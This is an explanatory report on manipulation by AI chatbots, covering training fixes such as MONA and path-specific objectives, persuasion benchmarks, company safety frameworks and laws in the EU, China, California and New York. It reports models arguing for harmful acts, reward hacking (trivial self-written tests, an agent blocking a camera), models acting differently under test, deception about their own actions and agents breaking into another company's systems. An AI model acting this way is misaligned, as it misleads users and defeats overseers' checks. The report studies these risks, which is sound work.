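Developers can also write down principles, such as being honest and respecting the user's right to decide, and train a model to follow them. In a method called constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers against the principles, then compares pairs of answers to provide the reward. This lets developers target methods of persuasion directly, rather than relying on raters to notice them. The model can also check far more answers than people could read.

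The method still depends on a model's ability to apply the principles. If the judging model mistakes the invented guarantee for a fact, a rule against deception won't help. Two principles can also conflict, as when a user asks for encouragement and an honest answer would discourage her. It is hard to tell how much written principles reduce manipulation, because developers combine them with other training. They don't guarantee good behaviour. *It's the Thought that Counts* reports that models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic produced persuasive messages that clearly broke their developers' published policies.

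Those messages came from the paper's test, the Attempt to Persuade Eval. It contains 600 statements in six categories, ranging from harmless facts to plainly harmful acts such as violent crimes. A second model plays a user who disagrees with the statement, and a judge model classifies each reply as an attempt to persuade or not, with refusals counted separately. GPT-4o's training to refuse harmful requests did not carry over to persuasion. It refused every time when asked directly for help with 100 plainly harmful acts, but when told to persuade someone else to commit them, it tried in 59 cases.

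Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, repeated the test on models released in late 2025.

| Model | Attempts to persuade on plainly harmful topics |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (earlier test) | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (earlier test) | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning setting | about 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning setting | about 25% |
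| GPT-5.1 | close to 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | close to 0% |

The results for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 show that developers can almost eliminate compliance with these requests. But Gemini 3 Pro did much worse on its low setting than its predecessor. Compliance rates for successive Gemini Pro versions rose and fell with no clear trend, so a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next.

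Refusals were much rarer on less extreme topics. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15% to 20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control of AI. Broader refusals would block more legitimate requests, because a novelist or a teacher training pupils to resist propaganda may have a good reason to ask for a persuasive falsehood. Refusals also don't prevent manipulation that nobody requested.

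### Cutting the path through the user's preferences

The methods described so far leave the incentive to manipulate in place and try to outweigh it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes removing the incentive. The paper calls part of a system's surroundings "delicate" if it is hard to say what the system should do with it and deliberately influencing it could easily do harm. Its standard example is a user's preferences.

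Ordinary training on a long conversation rewards a chatbot along two paths:

message → what the user learns → her ratings

message → **what the user wants** → her later ratings

A path-specific objective keeps the path through what she learns and cuts the link from the message to what she wants:

message → what the user learns → her ratings

message ✕ **what the user wants** → her later ratings

Her preferences still affect the calculation, but the developer replaces her actual ones with an estimate of what they would have been without the chatbot's influence. If the chatbot takes action *a*, her resulting preferences are Z(*a*) and the total reward is U(*a*, Z(*a*)). Ordinary training maximises this reward. The path-specific version instead maximises U(*a*, Z(*ā*)), where *ā* is a default action that the developer considers acceptable. The chatbot can't raise this reward by changing her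 preferences, because Z(*ā*) is the same whatever it does.

In the earlier toy example, informing the user earned 0.7 on every turn, while hooking her earned 0.5 at first and 0.9 once she was caught up in the excitement. If the developer calculates the reward as though she had never been caught up, hooking earns 0.5 on every turn, which is less than informing her earns, however long the conversation lasts.

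Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest three ways to estimate what a user's preferences would be without the system's influence. A developer can simulate how the preferences would develop under a trusted system, assume a rule for how they normally drift, or treat them as unchanged from the start.

A system trained this way gives up some reward. In the paper's illustration, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person stands on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns 10 points. The path-specific agent takes the long way round and earns 1. But if the person falls in by accident, it will use the short path, so it still responds to changes it didn't set out to cause. A chatbot trained this way would also have no incentive to help a reluctant reader learn to love difficult novels, because that benefit depends on changing what the reader wants.

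The researchers tested the method in the recommender simulation that Krueger and colleagues had used, in which users grow more interested in whatever they see. Users' preferences still drifted, but more slowly than under ordinary training, and with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat. Removing the incentive to change preferences is enough only if they are "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. That is doubtful for a vulnerable user. A recommender designed only to interest her will still radicalise her if the articles that interest her most happen to have that effect.

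The approach is also hard to apply in practice. Beyond a single step, the developer generally can't determine from experiments how much of an action's effect passes through each path, and so needs a simulation or strong assumptions about how people change. For a chatbot, it is also hard to decide what to count as delicate. If the developer cuts only the path through preferences, the chatbot is still rewarded for the false guarantee, because the guarantee works through the user's beliefs. But cutting the path through beliefs as well would remove the reward for telling her the truth.

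### Rewarding steps that a person approves

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes the incentive for plans that pay off later. It trains the system only on immediate reward, but because a short-sighted system may neglect the user's long-term interests, it adds an overseer, who judges how useful each step is likely to be in the future. If r_t is the reward at step *t*, ordinary training maximises

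r_1 + γr_2 + γ²r_3 + …

while MONA chooses each step to maximise only

r_t + approval_t

In the toy example, the chatbot loses 0.2 on the first turn by hooking the user, and her later ratings no longer make up for the loss. Hooking her is worthwhile only if the overseer gives the pushy message at least 0.2 more approval than the informative one. The chatbot can still pursue long-term plans, but it learns them from what the overseer thinks will work, not from what turns out to earn high ratings.

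Farquhar, Varma and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In the loan task, the model trained with MONA scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect its performance. In a programming task, a model wrote tests and then code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, which bad code could pass. The MONA model passed fewer of its own tests but wrote better code, as measured by tests the researchers had held back. In a simple grid world, an ordinary agent that planned far ahead blocked a camera so that it could collect the same reward twice, but the MONA agent didn't.

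The method works only if the overseer judges a step before seeing what it leads to. When the researchers instead based approval on the loan decisions that a fixed copy of the model then made, the trained model again learned to convey nationality through tone.

MONA doesn't address manipulation that is rewarded within a single reply, which is a serious limitation for chatbots. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues say it can't solve sycophancy, because flattery earns approval at once. A system trained with MONA also still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer into approving a step. And because it learns only strategies that make sense to the overseer in advance, it will miss good ones that people don't understand. The researchers' example is a famous move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which looked like a blunder to expert players but proved brilliant. They recommend better monitoring for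 current systems and regard MONA as preparation for much more capable ones.

### Simulated users and automated judges

After training, developers need to find out whether any of this has worked. They can use several kinds of test, and often combine them.

| Test | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trial with people | Measuring changes in opinions and choices | Slow, and unethical for the most dangerous topics |
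| Simulated users | Running thousands of conversations, including on dangerous topics | May not behave like real users |
| Automated judge | Counting attempts or cues in large numbers of replies | Unreliable on borderline cases |
| Fixed set of prompts | Comparing models under the same conditions | Covers only what its creators thought of |

Simulated users are useful for measuring how often a model tries to manipulate, but they can distort even that figure, as they did in Google DeepMind's experiments. In the Attempt to Persuade Eval, models tried to persuade less often as conversations continued, often because they drifted off the subject or started flattering the simulated user. The researchers therefore limited most conversations to three rounds, which is too short to show what a model does after a month of daily use.

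Automated judges do better with simple questions. Three researchers labelled a sample of replies from the same benchmark, and its judge agreed with their majority view 84% of the time on whether a reply was an attempt to persuade. On plainly harmful topics, agreement was 77%. When the judge had to rate how hard a model was trying on a 100-level scale, it did little better than chance and gave certain numbers, such as 85, repeatedly. The measured rate of attempts also depends on which model is the judge. With GPT-4o playing the user, five judge models put GPT-4o's rate of attempts on plainly harmful topics at between 56% and 65%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the user, the range was 57% to 74%. All of these rates are above half, but a developer shouldn't make much of a difference of a few points between two models.

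The Attempt to Persuade Eval tests whether a model obeys a harmful instruction, so it doesn't measure manipulation that nobody asked for. *DarkBench* (2025) comes closer to measuring that. It tests language models for dark patterns, which are designs that steer users towards choices they wouldn't otherwise make. The paper warns that its prompts, and its choice and definition of these patterns, may reflect its creators' assumptions. A model could therefore do well on the benchmark and still manipulate people in ways it doesn't test for. The paper also warns that someone could use the benchmark to train a model to be more manipulative.

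### What developers have published

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes pre-release tests of Gemini 3 Pro's propensity to manipulate and the efficacy of its manipulation. To measure propensity, the company had the model talk with simulated users and automatically counted its manipulative cues. Gemini 3 Pro used these cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when it only had to help someone decide and when it was told to persuade them and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use.

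To test efficacy, Google ran a trial with 610 people in the UK that compared a persuasive chatbot with information cards, as its nine later studies did. Both Gemini models changed opinions and behaviour more than the cards did on most measures. Google found no statistically significant difference between the two models and reported that the results weren't near its alert threshold, a warning level set below the critical capability level.

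Google's framework is concerned with harmful outcomes, so the threshold depends mainly on how effective the manipulation is. The increase in manipulative cues therefore mattered little in deciding whether Gemini 3 Pro had reached the threshold. Google said it would keep monitoring the behaviour and explore further ways to reduce it.

Kowal and colleagues dispute Google's reading of the efficacy results. They point out that on one measure, the odds of changing sides, Gemini 3 Pro's average result was more than double its predecessor's, but the trial had too few participants to establish a difference. They think the most likely explanation is that the newer model is more persuasive. The averages favor that explanation, but the estimates are too uncertain to support either it or the claim that the models are equally persuasive.

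A trial of this size can easily miss a real change. Suppose 200 people talk to each model, and the older one changes 30% of minds and the newer one 39%. The newer model has persuaded nearly a third more people, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from just below 0 to about 18 percentage points, so the result isn't statistically significant. The nine later studies were much larger, but they tested only Gemini 3 Pro, so they don't settle how it compares with earlier models. King (2026) reports in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that the company has released the materials for running such studies, which would let other researchers make the comparison.

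Outside testers also gave Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and found few overtly harmful replies. This seems to conflict with Kowal and colleagues' finding that the model would argue for almost anything. The results may differ because Kowal and colleagues always told the model to persuade someone. A model can have a low overall rate of harmful replies and still comply with one kind of harmful request nearly every time.

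Like Google, xAI includes manipulation in its safety assessments. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation as one of three dual-use capabilities, alongside cybersecurity and knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction.

### What a good test result can miss

A model that rarely tries to manipulate people may still be very good at it. Suppose one model uses manipulative tactics in 1% of conversations and changes the person's mind in 20% of those, while another uses them in 10% and succeeds in 1%. In a million conversations, the first model changes 2,000 people's minds and the second only 1,000, although the second looks ten times worse in a propensity test. Someone misusing the first model can also instruct it to use the tactics every time. A developer therefore needs to measure efficacy separately, with the model instructed to be as manipulative as it can. Even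 then, the result may apply only to the topic tested, since Gemini's effects were very different in finance and health.

Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. If a developer runs 1,000 test conversations and finds no manipulation, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, because the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 divided by the number of conversations. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for reality distortion in about 1 in 1,300 conversations with Claude. To rule out a rate that high, a developer would need about 3,900 conversations that resemble real use, without a single case. If only a few users are vulnerable, most of those conversations provide no information about how the model treats vulnerable users.

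Even a model with no aims of its own to protect may behave differently because it recognises a test. If training penalised manipulation mainly in conversations that looked like tests, the model could learn to avoid manipulation only in those conversations.

Google tests for situational awareness, a model's ability to work out and use relevant facts about its own circumstances. Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 such challenges, and 1 of 4 that required it to pursue a goal without raising suspicion. Outside testers found that in some limited circumstances it had a substantial tendency to deceive users or developers, for example about what it had done. Google DeepMind judged that this tendency was very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model was so poor at understanding its situation and avoiding detection. That argument will weaken if later models improve at both.

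Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Kowal and colleagues' standard instructions told the model that it was in a research study on persuasion and should persuade "as if your life depends on it". When they removed both statements, the rate at which Gemini 3 Pro tried to persuade on plainly harmful topics fell from almost 100% to 75%. Mentioning a study may have made the requests seem more acceptable, but the instruction to try hard could also explain the difference. Developers can check for this effect by running the same conversation with and without signs that it is a test. They can also look for manipulation in real conversations after release, as Sharma and colleagues did with Claude.

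## What company policies and laws require

Developers can choose whether to test for manipulation unless a policy or law requires it. Some company policies apply once a model can cause enough harm, and others set rules for the model's behavior at any level of ability. Most of the laws apply only once a product reaches the public.

### Google DeepMind's capability threshold

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the critical capability levels in its Frontier Safety Framework. These are levels of ability at which a model could pose a severe risk without safeguards. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, kept the manipulation threshold. A model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" by conversing with people. The changes must also be reasonably likely to cause additional harm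 on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

Version 3.1 also introduced lower thresholds for risks that are significant but not severe. Google set these for weapons and for models that can evade oversight, but not for manipulation.

For a model that reaches the manipulation threshold, Google recommends "Security Level 2+" to protect its weights from theft or tampering. This is the second level of a scale from the research organisation RAND, plus protection against insiders and well-resourced groups that don't work for a state. It can include background checks on staff and an incident team on call around the clock. Earlier versions of Google's framework recommended only Level 2, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI, a research group that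 studies AI governance.

Google has a separate set of safeguards against misuse, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring accounts and checking users' identities. It may apply these at any stage, but it requires them to reduce the risk of manipulation to an acceptable level only before external release, not for internal use or further development. For models that greatly accelerate AI research, the requirement also covers high-risk internal use.

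The difference arises because Google classes manipulation as misuse, in which someone uses the model to harm others. It considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with misuse by its own staff. But this approach doesn't address a model that manipulates the staff who test it. Google's lower threshold for "stealth and situational awareness" might cover that case, since it concerns models that could get around basic oversight and significantly undermine human control.

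The framework is a company policy, so Google itself decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The GovAI reviewer objects that Google doesn't say who can block a release, what happens when its teams disagree, or when it will consult outside experts.

### OpenAI's removal of persuasion, and its partial return

OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of the risks in its first Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, and promised not to release any model it rated above "medium" risk. In April 2025, it stopped tracking persuasion there, so a model's persuasiveness could no longer block its release under the framework.

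OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives two main reasons, one of which is that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards for showing where a piece of media came from. Such standards can help someone recognise a fake video, but they don't help a user who already knows she is talking to a chatbot.

The other reason is that persuasion doesn't meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to repair. OpenAI doesn't specify which of these criteria persuasion fails to meet. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Under this definition, an election decided by AI propaganda might not count as severe harm, even if nobody could reverse the result.

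OpenAI relies instead on usage rules and monitoring, though it says it continues to study how persuasive its models are. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Goldman and Kahn that it was not yet clear how the new approach would work in areas such as politics. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, called the company's argument "entirely unpersuasive" and reported a recommendation from OpenAI's own model o3 to restore persuasion at least as a "research category". OpenAI had created research categories in the same update for risks that don't yet meet its criteria but deserve further work. It could therefore have kept studying persuasion within the framework without making release depend on the results.

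New legal duties led OpenAI to address manipulation again in May 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European requirements, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, along with cyberattacks, weapons capable of mass casualties, and loss of control over a model. OpenAI defines three tiers of capability for each of the other risks, but none for manipulation. It describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

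That is close to OpenAI's position of April 2025, and the company says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. After its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting that framework too (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). The reported changes would strengthen monitoring during development, introduce alignment and security safeguards earlier, and tighten controls on post-training, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. They could help catch manipulation during training, but they did not include a new threshold for persuasion.

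### Rules for the model's own behaviour

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish documents describing how their models should behave. These documents cover ordinary conversations that fall far below any threshold for severe harm, but users can't sue a company simply because its model violated its document.

In its 2025 versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI told its models not to pursue their own agenda by steering users through psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selective emphasis. At a user's request, models could write general political arguments, including one-sided ones, but not messages that exploited the characteristics of a particular person or group.

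OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, including honesty and human agency. Under the revised version, models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, permits Claude to change people's beliefs by sharing evidence, giving arguments, and appealing to emotion or self-interest when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Claude may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. The constitution suggests that influencing someone in a way Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing is a warning sign. This resembles the philosophical accounts in which manipulation has to be hidden, but Anthropic uses it as a clue rather than a definition.

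A company that builds a product on Claude can restrict what it discusses, but can't turn it against the product's users. Anthropic's examples of what remains forbidden include creating false urgency, exploiting emotions and making threats, so Claude should refuse if a broker tells it to invent a deadline for buying a fund. Anthropic's honesty rules govern only what Claude itself sincerely asserts, so they don't cover helping a user write about manipulation. Claude should judge such a request by the harm it might do.

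Anthropic, Meta and xAI have been slower to set capability thresholds for manipulation. Anthropic said in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that it didn't yet understand highly persuasive AI well enough to make commitments about it. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. In August 2025, xAI required that a model lie less than half the time when pressured in a standard test, but it set no limit for manipulation. It has since assessed manipulation before a release, without deciding in advance what result would stop the release.

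### The European ban, element by element

The European Union's AI Act contains the most direct legal ban on manipulation by AI. Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025, and it covers anyone who puts a manipulative AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. To break the main ban, a system has to meet several conditions:

1. **Technique.** The system uses subliminal techniques, which work below the level of awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
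2. **Distortion.** The technique aims to distort someone's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. **Decision.** As a result, the person makes a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. **Harm.** The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Suppose a broker in Spain instructs the investment chatbot to say that the government insures a risky fund against losses, and a customer moves her life savings into the fund. The claim is false and the broker knows it, so the technique is deceptive. The customer can't make an informed decision about risk if she believes there is none, which satisfies the second condition. Her decision meets the third if she would have kept her money in the bank had she known the truth. The law counts serious financial loss as significant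 harm, and the loss only has to be reasonably likely, so the broker could be in breach even if the fund did well.

Article 5 doesn't apply if she invests only €20. The chatbot has deceived her just as much, but losing €20 would hardly be significant harm. Article 5 therefore doesn't cover process harm on its own. It also doesn't apply if the chatbot honestly describes the fund's record and she then loses everything, because the chatbot has used no forbidden technique.

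Other European law partly fills the first gap. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans traders from falsely claiming that an offer is about to expire in order to rush a consumer into a decision. A trader whose chatbot invented such a deadline would break that rule, however little the consumer spent.

The third condition may be the hardest to prove, because nobody can observe what the customer would have done without the false claim. But Article 5 also protects groups, so a regulator could compare many customers who heard the claim with similar ones who didn't. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, people were about twice as likely to move to a bad purchase after talking to a manipulative chatbot as after a neutral one. A similar difference in a real product would be evidence of distortion, though it couldn't show which customers the chatbot had swayed.

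According to the explanatory recitals of the EU AI Act, a manipulative technique can fall under Article 5 even if nobody intended the harm, although the article uses the word "purposefully". A technique can also count if people notice it but can't resist it. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 also discuss systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data, or by gaming the human feedback used to train them. Article 5 may therefore apply to a company's chatbot even if nobody told it to manipulate.

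A second ban in Article 5 covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It too requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but the technique need not be deceptive. It could therefore apply to a companion app that exploits a child's fear of being abandoned. National authorities can fine a company that breaks either ban up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

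Neither ban restricts laboratory work. The AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but this exclusion doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions.

### European duties for the largest models

The AI Act covers the development of the largest general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models must evaluate them and reduce the risks that could arise from their development, release or use. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers have two extra years to comply for models that were already on the market.

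Companies can show they meet the duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. According to Goldman and Kahn, some members of the European Parliament objected in April 2025 that the latest draft had made testing for threats to democracy voluntary. The final version, published that July, names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess.

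The code's definition covers influence over large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It emphasises long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. A dishonest chatbot that ruins one saver financially wouldn't meet this definition, but a model that subtly misled ministers might, even if few other people used it. OpenAI also defines the risk as the strategic distortion of behaviour, but its examples, such as influence operations and election interference, all involve someone misusing the model.

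Signatories must assess these risks repeatedly, including at set points during training, and report to the Commission's AI Office by the time they release the model. They must also define measurable tiers for each of the four named risks, based on what the model can do. Google's critical capability level is at least an attempt at such a tier. OpenAI's framework has no equivalent, and the company's preference for monitoring after release is hard to reconcile with the code's emphasis on evaluating a model beforehand.

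The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to meet the Act's requirements, but it can show that it does in another way.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission could require OpenAI to explain how it judges manipulation risk without using tiers. Google's and OpenAI's own frameworks don't give outsiders that power.

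### Companion chatbots in China, California and New York

China's rules on AI services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally took effect on 15 July 2026. A draft published by the Cyberspace Administration of China in December 2025 addressed manipulation more directly than the American laws do. It prohibited emotional manipulation that harms users' mental health, and the use of misleading information or "emotional traps" to push users into unreasonable decisions.

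The draft also barred developers from designing these products with the goal of replacing users' social lives, controlling their psychology or making them dependent. Providers would be responsible for safety from the design stage onwards, and would have to watch for signs of dependence and remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use. They would also have to let users leave when they asked to, which would rule out most of the farewell messages pressing users to stay that De Freitas and colleagues recorded. Authorities could order changes and suspend a service that refused to make them. The draft also required training data to reflect "core socialist values", which would give the state influence over what companions say as well as how they say it.

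California and New York laws focus on disclosure and self-harm. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

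New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires companies to have a procedure for suicidal users and to tell all users, including adults, that the companion isn't human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours if it continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

These reminders may help someone who has started to believe that a companion is a person. They do little to prevent manipulative tactics, since a chatbot could say it is artificial and then beg the user not to leave. An early version of the California bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards designed to keep people engaged, but legislators removed that provision.

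California's separate law on the most advanced models, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which it defines to include risks from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Manipulation counts mainly when it is part of one of these, for example if a model acting without meaningful human oversight stole at least $1 billion by deceiving people.

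### Which rules reach development

| Rule | What it covers | When it applies | What can follow from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's critical capability level | Manipulation that could cause severe harm | Security once a model reaches the level, misuse safeguards before external release | The company decides |
| OpenAI's usage rules | Misuse by customers | After release | Loss of access |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulation that causes or is likely to cause significant harm | On the market, in service or in use | Fine of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |
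| EU duties for the largest models | Large-scale or high-level manipulation, among other systemic risks | During development and after release | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, or withdrawal of the model |
| China's rules (December 2025 draft) | Emotional manipulation and dependence | From design onwards | Orders to change or suspend the service |
| California's SB 243 | Disclosure and self-harm | In operation | Lawsuits by injured users |
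| New York's companion law | Disclosure and self-harm | In operation | Penalties of up to $15,000 a day |

A rule about finished products can still affect training, because a company that expects a fine for a manipulative chatbot has a reason to train it differently. That incentive is strongest when regulators can detect the manipulation.

The European duties for large models don't depend on anyone discovering harm first, but they leave many developers out. Llama-3.1-8B, which Hackenburg and colleagues made about as persuasive as an older GPT-4o, has 8 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens. A common estimate of the calculations needed for training is

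6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²³

That is about 7% of the European threshold. A small company could therefore train such a model to be more persuasive without having to assess it for systemic risk, and Article 5 would apply only once the company released it or put it to use.
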